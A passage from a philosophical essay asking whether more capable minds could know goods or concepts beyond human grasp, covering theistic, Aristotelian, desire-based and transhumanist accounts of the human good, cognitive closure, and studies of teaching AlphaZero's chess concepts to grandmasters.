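Many religious thinkers would say that examples like the travellers miss what is special about God. An alien breeder is only a powerful being with plans, whereas God is the source of value itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential argument of this kind holds that higher goods, and moral rules that bind everyone, could not exist without God, though lower goods such as animal pleasure could. If that is right, Joan can't use her sense of worth to show that God's purpose is worthless, because whatever she gets right about worth depends on God.

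Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* raises a difficulty for this view. If God chooses a purpose because it is good, its goodness doesn't come from God's choice. But if it is good only because God chose it, then feeding the travellers would be a good purpose if God chose it. One answer is that the standard of goodness is God's loving nature, which would never lead God to choose anything cruel. Alston compared God to the metal bar that defined the metre until 1960, since nobody could sensibly have asked whether that bar was really a metre long.

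This might explain where value comes from, but Joan would still have to recognise the right standard. If a powerful mind told her that it was the source of all value and wanted her to neglect her daughter, what she already thinks about love would give her good reason not to believe it. A believer can accept this and may add that God gave people a sense of good and bad so that they could tell the true source of value from a false one. The religious account then gives Joan some reason to trust her present judgement.

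Metz raises a different problem for the view that only God could make life meaningful. He thinks the best reason for holding it is that God has perfections nothing else has, such as being outside time and having no parts. But it is hard to see how a being outside time could have a purpose, since pursuing an aim seems to involve first wanting something and then bringing it about. Metz isn't sure that this objection succeeds. If it does, the perfections that would make God uniquely able to give life meaning would also prevent God from giving us a purpose.

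### Mulgan's indifferent universe

Tim Mulgan's *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) defends the possibility that the universe has a purpose in which humans don't matter, even as a means to it. Mulgan admits that he hasn't yet converted anyone. He explains in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?* that the usual arguments for God, such as the argument that a universe friendly to life needs an explanation, show at most that there is some God or purpose, not that it cares about us. The usual arguments against God, such as the argument from suffering, show at most that there is no God who cares about us. Both sets of arguments are therefore compatible with a purpose that is indifferent to us.

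Mulgan also argues that a God who cared about humans would have given them better minds. A Christian reviewer of *Purpose in the Universe* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that every finite being could have a better mind than it has. By Mulgan's reasoning, then, no finite being could matter to God, however wise it was. Mulgan could still rely on the argument from suffering, which doesn't depend on how intelligent humans are.

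If Mulgan is right about the universe, Joan might live differently in three ways. She would have an extra reason to study subjects such as cosmology that might reveal the universe's purpose. She could admire or even worship a God who took no interest in her. And if she learned what the purpose was, she could give more weight to activities that resemble it. For example, if the universe exists because it contains complex things that follow simple mathematical laws, Mulgan thinks this would be a reason to rank ordered, imaginative creativity above frivolous pleasures. If Joan had valued an evening on the phone at 10 and one composing music at 9, an extra 2 for composing would reverse the order, though the phone call would still be worth 10.

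She could make this change only if she knew what the purpose was, so a hidden purpose would affect her choices much less. She might also ask why she should imitate a universe that is indifferent to her. Mulgan can reply that the universe's purpose reflects objective values, which give everyone reasons to act, but that reply depends on value realism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he must also answer the charge that his view leaves no room for human well-being.

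### Whether our test of worth is sound

Humans might have a purpose that nobody has discovered, but Joan's life could still have meaning if she doesn't serve it. The purpose might be no better than feeding the travellers, and her friendships might be worthwhile without it. Someone who thinks her life would be meaningless without this purpose has to show that nothing else could give it meaning. Neither Nozick's idea of the unlimited nor the idea of God as the source of value clearly shows this.

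But people who reject the role of food for travellers are trusting their own sense of what is worthwhile, which the argument for doubt calls into question. If a more capable mind had told a gentleman who fought duels that the purpose of human life was to live together in peace, he might have trusted his own sense too, and dismissed this as a purpose for cowards. He would have applied his test correctly, but it was a bad test. Joan could be making a similar mistake when she thinks that no purpose worth serving could require her to give up her friends.

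A more capable mind might tell someone about an unknown good instead of a purpose. She would want to know whether her life would go better with it, but she would not have to ask whose plan it belonged to or why she should serve it. Nagel's argument is about larger purposes, so it doesn't settle whether the good would improve her life.

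## The view that the human good depends on human nature and human concerns

Some philosophers think that what is good for people depends on what people are, or on what they care about, and that another mind can't change this just by being cleverer. Similarly, dung is good for the beetle that Joan watched, even though it is no good for Joan and she knows far more than the beetle. On this view, an unknown good would improve Joan's life only if it suited a creature like her or connected with her concerns. This gives her another objection to premise 3 of the argument for doubt, that unknown values could change the verdict on human lives.

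### Aristotle's function argument

The oldest well-known version is in the first book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A good flute player, for example, is one who plays the flute well.
2. Carpenters have a function, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if human beings had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and other animals also perceive things, so what remains is the use of reason.
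4. So the human good is to use reason well, over a complete life.

Aristotle used "function" to mean the activity characteristic of a kind of thing. He didn't mean that someone had made humans to do a job, which is the idea Baier found insulting.

Step 3 is the weakest. Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that humans also stand out for making fire and for killing things for fun, but nobody infers that a good life consists of these. Reason is also not peculiar to humans if gods or aliens can reason. Aristotle thought that the gods contemplate, and in the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that the best human life is the one most like theirs. A god might therefore know a good deal about how Joan should live, and might tell her to spend less time on the phone and more on contemplating subjects such as astronomy.

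Elsewhere in the same work, though, Aristotle says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if it meant becoming someone else. He also doubts that we wish our friends the greatest good, which is to become gods, because we would then lose them as friends. He takes a person's good to be what is good for her as a human being.

### Foot on living kinds

The philosopher Philippa Foot revived this approach in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She began with plain descriptions of how a kind of living thing lives, such as "oaks have deep roots" and "wolves hunt in packs". Such descriptions can be true even when most individuals don't fit them. Acorns grow into oaks, even though most acorns rot or are eaten. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too. Foot thought we evaluate humans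 in the same way. People need to trust one another, so someone who breaks promises lightly has a defect.

Foot did not reduce the human good to survival and reproduction. A person who decides against having children can still live a good life, and Foot counted home, family, work and friendship among the things that can make people deeply happy. On this account, Joan's friends are good for her because she belongs to a kind of animal that needs company. Dung isn't worthless to beetles just because Joan has no use for it. Likewise, an alien from a solitary species could not show that company is worthless to humans.

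The alien might still understand human nature better than we do. Vets know things about what is good for dogs that no dog knows, and they learned them by studying dogs. An alien that had studied humans for ten thousand years might have discovered that children do best when five or six adults raise them together. It could then tell Joan that her daughter would be better off with more adults raising her. But its evidence would be about humans, and Joan could ask to see it.

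Critics of Foot object that jealousy and violence are also part of human nature, and have sometimes helped people to survive and have children. If we leave them out of the human good because they are bad, we are relying on the kind of judgement Joan wanted to check. Another difficulty is that Joan may not be typical. If she could never enjoy company, however well she understood it, it would be odd to insist that company was good for her because most humans need it.

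### Railton's requirement

The philosopher Peter Railton turned that second difficulty into a requirement. He held that a person's good must connect with what she would find to some degree compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and informed. Without this connection, he thought, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", a phrase Fanciullo quotes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*. Fanciullo adds that many philosophers think Railton expressed something true but disagree about exactly what it was.

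The requirement would be too strict if it covered only what people already want. In *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances and never reasons badly. The second Lonnie would want the first to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

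A person's informed self and actual self have different needs, so Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual self. The LessWrong user crazy88, who co-wrote a post on the forum about such theories, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Her fully informed self already knows when the film starts and has no wish to look up the time, but would want her to do so.

On this account, a more capable mind could know a person's good better than the person does. A doctor who examined Lonnie would have known his good better than he did. Similarly, a mind that knew all Joan's memories, moods and habits might predict much better than she could what a fully informed Joan would want for her. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition depends on predictions of this kind. But the mind could not discover that Joan's good lay in something she would not care about however much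 she learned about it.

If attitudes are what make things good, though, it is not obvious why better-informed attitudes should count for more. The philosopher David Enoch compares the problem to charging a watch. You charge the battery so that the watch will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, you would have no such reason to charge it. Enoch concludes that philosophers who correct people's desires with information are treating those desires as a guide to a good that doesn't depend on them.

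Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information lets people respond to what their options are really like. A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, longs for a marriage she can't have. Sobel also describes someone carefully testing which ice cream she likes best. She might clean her palate between flavours and vary their order, in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoiled the first one, but the result still depends only on what she likes. If Sobel is right, a mind that corrected Joan's beliefs about her options would still serve her own attitudes.

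### Can one viewpoint take in every life?

Sobel is also one of the main critics of Railton's kind of theory. A fully informed Joan would have to know what every life open to the actual Joan is like. In a 1994 paper, Sobel claimed that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The monk in the earlier example has known only the monastery. Joan can't find out what his life is like for him while she remembers her school runs, so she would have to forget them first.

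Sobel therefore considered an ideal Joan who lives each life in turn, forgets it, and recovers all her memories at the end. He found several problems with this idea, as crazy88's post explains.

- Remembering a life is different from living it. She might recall the monk's peace as boredom.
- The process might drive her mad.
- Her outlook will change over time, so there will be many ideal Joans, and they may give conflicting advice.
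- After living some superb lives, she might decide that the actual Joan would be better off dead, as people might think about their own future after severe brain damage.

The last problem, as with the beetle, is that the ideal Joan is supposed to speak for the actual Joan but may look down on her as much as any alien would.

Connie Rosati raised related objections, which Norlin (1995) reviews in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. For example, a woman may freely tell her friends their faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her ideal adviser must feel for them. But then the adviser will care about something that may not move the woman, just as a chocolate-hater need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness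 changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no character of her own with which to prefer one.

Norlin thinks Rosati never quite shows that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to have all the information there is. A theory could instead be based on what Joan would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That adviser would be easier to recognise as Joan, but she could say nothing about lives that no human can imagine.

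We can make many comparisons without a perfect judge. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, one commenter imagines that Alice spends a day reading a good book while angry baboons beat up Bob. It is easy to see that Alice had the better day. We can't compare some lives, but that gives us no reason to doubt the comparisons we can make.

Sobel later became more hopeful. According to Bramble's review of Sobel's book *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel suggests comparing possible futures two at a time, or scoring each life by how far the person's preferences within it are satisfied, such as 74 percent. Bramble doubts that either method would work, because a person's preferences about her own life may be poorly informed if she knows little about the alternatives. The monk, for example, would score close to 100 percent even if he would have loved being a gardener.

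Another proposal, in crazy88's post, is to simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and trade with one another. Voting alone can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three future versions of Joan rank three lives.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan at 50 | Teaching | Music | Travel |
| Joan at 65 | Music | Travel | Teaching |
| Joan at 80 | Travel | Teaching | Music |

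Teaching beats music, music beats travel, and travel beats teaching, each by two votes to one, so every life loses to another. Trading might break the deadlock if some of the Joans cared more than others, but someone would have to decide how to compare the strength of their wishes. The post offers the model as a rough way of finding out what a person values. It might be good enough for that, but it is less promising as a definition of what is good for her.

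These objections also imply a limit on what a more capable mind could know. If Joan's good is whatever a fully informed Joan would want for her, and no informed Joan could compare two very different lives, then neither life is better for her than the other, and a more capable mind would have no fact to discover about which is better.

### Goods that only enhanced beings could enjoy

In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom argues that value can depend on human attitudes and still include goods beyond human imagination. He relies on a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, who sums it up in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1989) as "Roughly, values are what we are disposed to value". For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes doesn't value smoking. On Bostrom's reading, something is a value for you if you would want to want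 it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. For example, there may be music too complex for any human brain to follow. If you would treasure it once you could follow it, it is already a value for you, and you don't have to give up your present values to pursue it.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar disagreed, and he and Bostrom debated the question in *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno 2007), a set of letters in a bioethics journal. Agar had pointed out that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, yet nobody thinks we should adopt their values. He saw no more reason to adopt the values of posthumans, beings whose abilities would greatly exceed ours. Bostrom accepted that we have no general reason to do so. A very intelligent posthuman might be corrupt or lack some special sensitivity to value. If value depends on our attitudes,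 we have even less reason to defer to the posthuman.

He claimed that people already care about things that only posthumans could fully have. His plainest example was health, since people still want to avoid cancer after they turn seventy. He estimated that if we eliminated lethal diseases and the other causes of death stayed the same, people would live for about a thousand years on average, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying from something else, such as a car crash.

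Agar replied that Bostrom had misread Lewis, who was trying to identify the values we have now, not those we would have after a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or a huge increase in intelligence. Agar imagines a drunk who says she wants to drive home. If she pictured the journey vividly enough, she would see the danger and realise that she did not value driving home. She has to picture driving with her own slow reactions, and the fact that a perfect being might drive faultlessly when drunk is irrelevant. In Agar's view, the tastes of posthumans are equally irrelevant to what humans should value in music. He compares Bostrom to someone prepared to buy a house without seeing it.

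The dispute is about how much a person can change before her verdict no longer counts as hers. Tasting pineapple for the first time barely changes a person, so if she likes it, that is good evidence about her. A lobotomy clearly changes her too much. Bostrom's favourite comparison, a baby growing up, falls in between. He says that the opportunity to become posthuman can be good for us in the way that being able to grow up is good for a baby, even though growing up changes a baby enormously.

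Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, argues that an adult who doesn't expect radical enhancement can reject the authority of an enhanced judge who finds her love for her husband worthless. Parents rightly stop an eight-year-old from getting married or joining the army, because his adult self will know better and might regret it. Agar thinks the adult self has this authority because most children want and expect to grow up. But a boy who had resolved never to grow up would still be unwise to join the army. Agar could reply that the boy will grow up whatever he resolves, whereas an adult won't become posthuman by getting older.

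If that reply works, Joan may ignore what an enhanced Joan would think of her friends, but it doesn't follow that she would be wrong to become that person. By Agar's own reasoning, if she decided to undergo enhancement, her future self's opinions would begin to matter to her present choices.

### Where the species boundary comes in

Agar builds a more general argument on what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences which members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another. He thinks it would be bad for him, given his values, to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, though he doesn't consider either inferior to us. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that radical enhancement would probably create a new species and that its supporters should have to show that they can avoid the worst outcomes.

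*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post on the book, raises an obvious question for any relativist. If something has no value from our standpoint but great value from another, why not adopt the other one? Agar answers that we would lose things we now care about, such as distinctively human ways of relating to the people closest to us. This is a good reason for Joan to hesitate, but whether it is a good reason to refuse depends on what she would gain, which she can't yet assess.

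It is also unclear why the loss should happen at the boundary of the species. According to Bronstein's (2010) review of *Humanity's End*, Agar defines a species as a group whose members can normally reproduce with one another and want to. Bronstein doubts that this definition would be much use if most reproduction took place in a petri dish. She nevertheless shares Agar's suspicion that posthumans would not enjoy what we enjoy, just as few people take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, as our close relatives the chimpanzees do.

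An alien that had raised a child and grieved for a friend might understand Joan's life better than some humans do. Having the capacities and attachments that her goods depend on seems to be what matters. Belonging to the same species is a useful sign of these, but perhaps no more than that. Replacing species with these capacities and attachments brings Agar's position much closer to Railton's and removes the sharp distinction he wanted between humans and posthumans.

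### Bernard Williams's wiser visitors

Bernard Williams defended the importance people give to being human against philosophers who call it a prejudice similar to racism or sexism. In a description of his lecture (University of Oregon, *The Human Prejudice*), he says their view involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". He argues in the published essay, *The Human Prejudice* (Williams 2006), that humans can matter to one another without mattering to the universe. The universe has no point of view, so it can't overrule our judgments.

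Williams then imagines benevolent, fair and far-sighted visitors from space who study our history and conclude that things in this part of the universe will never go well until they remove us. Someone who thinks we should always judge impartially may have no good reply to them. Williams thinks a human being could reasonably resist anyway, and that the only question left is which side you are on.

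Peter Singer, one of the philosophers Williams was criticising, replied that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubters look like traitors. Julian Savulescu objected that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism. Grau (2016) defends Williams against both in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

Loyalty to humans may also conflict with loyalty to what humans care about. *Species identity* describes self-centred, aggressive creatures with a lot of human DNA, and other beings that look after the planet and each other much better than we do. Someone who values kindness might well side with the second group. Williams's question is harder to answer in such a case, because siding with the visitors would also mean siding with some of our own values.

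Even if the visitors were right, they would have shown only that the universe would go better without us. Joan's life could still be good for her, just as a holiday paid for with stolen money may be good for the burglar even though it would be better if he had never been able to pay for it. The visitors might have an excellent case for removing Joan without showing that she is wrong to think her friendships make her life go well.

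### Which of Joan's judgements could a higher mind correct?

Some of Joan's judgements about her life would be easier to correct than others, and which ones depends partly on which account of her good is true.

| Joan's judgement | If her good depends on human nature | If it depends on what an informed Joan would want for her |
|---|---|---|
| My daughter is doing well. | The mind could correct this if the girl lacked something that children need. | It could correct this by telling Joan facts about her daughter that she would care about. |
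| A job far away would be bad for me. | It could correct this if the job met human needs better than her present life does. | It could correct this if Joan would like the job more than she expects. |
| Friendship is good for me. | It would have to show that people can flourish just as well without friends. | It would have to show that she would stop wanting friends if she understood friendship better. |
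| No life could be better for me than mine. | It could correct this by describing a better human life. | It could correct this unless the lives were too different to compare. |

The third judgement is the hardest to overturn on either account, because Joan and most other people have long experience of friendship. She could more easily be wrong about a particular friend, who might secretly despise her. A higher mind could not, on either account, find friendship worthless to her for reasons that have nothing to do with human beings or her own concerns.

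Suppose the mind told Joan instead that nothing matters, because no way the world could go is better than any other. If her good comes from her concerns, she could apparently accept this and carry on as before. Bramble finds this hard to accept, because he thinks that if he came to believe that nothing mattered, he would lose his motivation to live and would see other people's sense of purpose as a delusion. A defender of attitude-dependence can say that the mind has ruled out only a kind of value that Joan never needed. But if she shared Bramble's reaction, the news would be bad for her, since she would have lost much of what she cared about.

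### Could humans still be wrong?

If our good depends on us, it may seem that we can never be mistaken about it. This is a fair objection to one family of theories, life satisfaction theories, which measure well-being by how satisfied people are with their lives overall. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that these theories are really a kind of desire theory. He also thinks they are the only accounts on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well. If such a theory is true and someone is satisfied with their life as a whole, a more capable mind has very little to correct.

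The other accounts leave plenty of room for error. Lonnie, for example, is wrong about the milk. Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, points out that we treat statements about a person's good as true or false and defend them with evidence. In Foot's account, a whole society can be wrong, because what humans need doesn't depend on what they think they need. The gentlemen who believed that they had to be ready to fight duels could all have agreed and still been mistaken. Foot's view even counts as value realism on Street's definition, although it makes the human good depend on facts about humans.

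A realist may still object that it seems possible to be mistaken about what is good for you even with full information and perfect reasoning, which Railton's account rules out. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. On Railton's account, if the man would still want this for himself with full information and perfect reasoning, it is good for him, and nobody can correctly tell him that he is wasting his life. Bramble similarly thinks that a person has missed something if they know everything about an innocent stranger and remain unmoved by how the stranger's life goes.

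Sobel answers that people like that would be so unusual that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about them. This answer helps Joan, who isn't like that, but it makes it hard to use the same intuitions to test theories about very unfamiliar minds.

Joan could also be wrong and never find out. If Bostrom's reading of Lewis is correct, there may be something she would treasure more than anything in her present life. A more capable mind could know this but be unable to tell her what it is, because she would first need a concept that no human has.

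## Are there ideas that humans could never learn?

Premise 2 of the argument for doubt is that more capable minds could know of values humans cannot conceive. Past conceptual change is not direct evidence that any idea is permanently beyond humans, so people who believe in permanent limits have had to argue for them in other ways.

### Bats and nine-year-olds

In a 1974 paper, Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes, and Nagel thought this must feel like something to the bat. We can study a bat's brain or imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells us only what it would be like for us to behave like a bat. Nagel inferred "the existence of facts beyond the reach of human concepts" (quoted in Shanahan, 2025, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*).

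Nagel gave a more general argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. He imagined a species in which everyone is like this. Its members can talk and count, and know a good deal about their surroundings. Maxwell's equations are true in their world too. If one of them wondered whether some truths were beyond everyone like her, she would be right. Nagel thought we could easily be in her position.

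The comparison with nine-year-olds avoids one weakness of the comparison with dogs, because nine-year-olds can ask whether they are missing something. David Wolpert (2022), a physicist and computer scientist, suggests that we might be unable to conceive of something as basic as a question, just as a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't conceive of questions. He argues that human language is severely limited, and that human mathematics may be too, because people ultimately formulate it in language.

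We can put everything we know into words and symbols, but that would be true even if there were much that they couldn't express. The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a fisherman who used a net with two-inch holes and concluded that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

We can sometimes prove, without giving an example, that there are things we can't describe, so talking about ideas that nobody can conceive need not be self-defeating. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, use a proof of this kind, which goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose we number all the finite descriptions in some language that pick out a set of whole numbers. We can then define a new set that includes a description's number only if the described set leaves that number out. If description 1 is "the even numbers", its set leaves out 1, so ours includes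 1. If description 2 is "the numbers below ten", its set includes 2, so ours leaves out 2. Our set therefore differs from every set on the list, so no description on the list picks it out.

However, the proof gives premise 2 little support. Nearly all the sets that cannot be described are arbitrary collections that matter to nobody. The proof also applies to any mind that relies on finite descriptions, so an alien that wrote books would have the same limit.

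### McGinn on consciousness

Colin McGinn, who introduced the term "cognitive closure", argued in 1989 that it probably prevents humans from understanding how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains this, then considered how we could form a concept of that property.

1. We can look inward, but this shows us our experiences and nothing about the brain.
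2. We can examine the brain, but this shows us only things in space, such as cells and electrical activity.
3. We can infer hidden causes from what we see in the brain, but to explain cells and electrical activity we only ever need more concepts of the same physical kind.
4. So we have no way to form the concept we need.

According to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, McGinn thought that our perceptual capacity restricts which concepts we can form. He did not think consciousness was a miracle, and a mind that forms concepts differently might find the explanation of consciousness quite ordinary.

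Step 3 is open to doubt, because scientists have often introduced concepts unlike anything they could observe. McGinn also saw some support for his view in the long failure to solve the problem. But Hossenfelder (2010) argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that a lack of progress can never show that a limit is fundamental, because people may just be missing a piece of knowledge that they will find later.

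In a 2017 paper, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry raised a different objection, that people can represent things they don't find intuitive. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space, but students learn to calculate distances in it by using a fourth coordinate in addition to the usual three. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make very accurate predictions, though many say it never feels natural. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn has shown at most that a correct theory of consciousness would leave us feeling that we still didn't understand, and that scientists could still find the theory, write it down and test it.

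If they are right, many supposed examples of closure show only that our imagination is limited. This argument applies less well to Nagel's bat, because we could have a complete theory of echolocation and still not know what the bat's experience is like.

### Could there be thoughts that nobody could translate?

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we can even make sense of a mind with concepts entirely unlike ours.

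1. Creatures that think have a language, or something like one. If their concepts were entirely different from ours, we could not translate any of it.
2. To treat their noises as a language, we have to suppose that some of their sentences are true.
3. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
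4. So we can't make sense of a language that is largely true but completely untranslatable.
5. So nothing could show us that a creature had thoughts entirely beyond translation, as opposed to no thoughts at all.

Davidson considered a way round this. Suppose we can translate the language of people from Saturn, and they tell us they can translate the language of Pluto, which we can't. He replied that we would then have to wonder whether the Saturnian word we had translated as "translating" really meant that.

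He also argued against partial differences. To translate anyone, we have to assume they agree with us about most things. If an alien then says something that sounds absurd, we can't easily tell whether it has a different concept or just a different opinion.

Nagel answered Davidson with his nine-year-olds. One of them could repeat Davidson's argument word for word and conclude that it makes no sense to talk of truths that her people could never express. She would be wrong, because Maxwell's equations are such truths. Davidson's defenders could reply that the example works only because we already have the concepts she lacks, so it doesn't show that we can make sense of truths beyond our own concepts. But the nine-year-old could say the same about any truth beyond her own concepts.

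Joan's worry applies even to a mind that she could partly understand. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, and they can understand much of what we say. A more capable mind might similarly talk to Joan about her daughter and the weather, yet have further concepts that it couldn't explain to her. Davidson's argument is much weaker against a mind like that, because its ordinary conversation would be good evidence that it could think.

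Shanahan draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to reach a conclusion about consciousness that is close to Davidson's. He argues that if a being's behaviour were truly inscrutable, we could not apply our concept of consciousness to it. But beings can become less inscrutable as we get to know them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes how people came to see octopuses as conscious by watching them and studying their nervous systems. The British parliament recognised octopuses as sentient in 2022 without anyone having to find out from the inside what it was like to be one.

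### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, denies that any explanation is permanently beyond us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning we can come to understand anything that anyone can understand.

Deutsch's case starts from computers. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation that any other machine could, if it had the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch later argued that a universal computer could simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. An alien's brain is a physical process, so whatever it does to understand something is a computation that other computers could also perform. Human brains can follow any program too, at least with pencil and paper. So Deutsch thinks a more capable mind could differ from ours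 only in speed and memory, and we can build machines to make up for both. He compares believing that some explanations are beyond us to believing in the supernatural.

But a person can run a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who can't read Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Suppose Joan followed an alien's program in the same way, writing out each step on paper, and one second of the alien's thought took 10^15 steps. At one step a second, she would need about 32 million years. Some of Searle's critics say that the man and the rule book together understand Chinese. Even if Joan and her paper together understood the alien's thought, Joan herself would still not know what it was about.

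Deutsch thinks understanding requires the ability to create new explanations, not just to follow rules, and that humans have this ability in full. This doesn't follow from Turing's result, because an old laptop is also universal in Turing's sense, apart from its limited memory, yet it doesn't create new explanations.

Deutsch can support the further claim by pointing out how much humans have explained, from the insides of stars to the first moments of the universe, with brains that evolved to find food and mates. He also thinks that a mind either has this general ability or lacks it, which would make Nagel's nine-year-olds impossible unless they were only short of memory or speed. Nagel would reply that actual people have limits of this kind, and that extra time doesn't always remove them. They therefore disagree about whether extra time, memory and tools would be enough for such people,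 which the theory of computation doesn't settle.

### Four grandmasters and a chess machine

Researchers have tried to teach people concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. This suggests that very different minds may develop overlapping concepts when they face the same problem.

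Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans didn't already have. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero rated best with worse lines it had evaluated, and searched its network for patterns that distinguished them. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

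They then recruited four grandmasters, including Dommaraju Gukesh and former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
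|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the black king, so the bishop move was less wasteful than it looks. AlphaZero could later come out ahead even after giving up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of the four new ones after studying the solutions.

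The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but missed its move in a later puzzle based on the same concept. The researchers suggest that human players learn early on to protect the king and count the pieces, and that AlphaZero never acquired these habits. They thought the concept might be inherently difficult or might just take more examples to learn.

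The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other difficult puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The new concepts also seem to combine ideas that players already had, such as weakening a king's defences, in unusual ways.

A bigger problem for Deutsch's side is that the researchers selected concepts that seemed teachable. Their teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many of those were probably useless or applied to only one position, so we can't conclude that AlphaZero has many unlearnable ideas. But because of this selection, the study can't show that every concept is teachable. It shows only that the best human players, who had spent most of their lives playing chess, can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas.

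### Proofs that people have yet to understand

In mathematics, machines can now produce results faster than people can absorb them. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pierucci and colleagues report that about ten thousand AI agents worked on it, and that the proof came with a computer-checkable version. We can therefore know that a theorem is true before anyone has a good grasp of why.

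In the same month, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This was already a common view among mathematicians. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) describes the subject's primary goal as expanding human understanding. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston's 1994 remark that "What we are producing is human understanding."

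None of the mathematicians says that the new proofs are beyond human understanding. People may need years to work through them, but taking years to learn something is different from being unable to learn it. The statement matters here because it separates having a correct answer from understanding it. If a machine correctly told Joan that her life was good, she would have the answer without understanding it. She might want to know what was good about her life, as the mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true.

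### Alien concepts in language models

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use concepts for which humans have no adequate equivalent, which they call xeno-representations. In one of their invented examples, a pattern inside a model becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. We might call this "overturned expectations", but the pattern could represent something more precise than our phrase conveys.

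One proposal is to look for a pattern in an AI model that researchers can find repeatedly and alter to change the model's behaviour, but can't describe in any stable way. Researchers could then study the concept without knowing what it means, much as biologists can record whale calls and work out their structure without being able to translate them.

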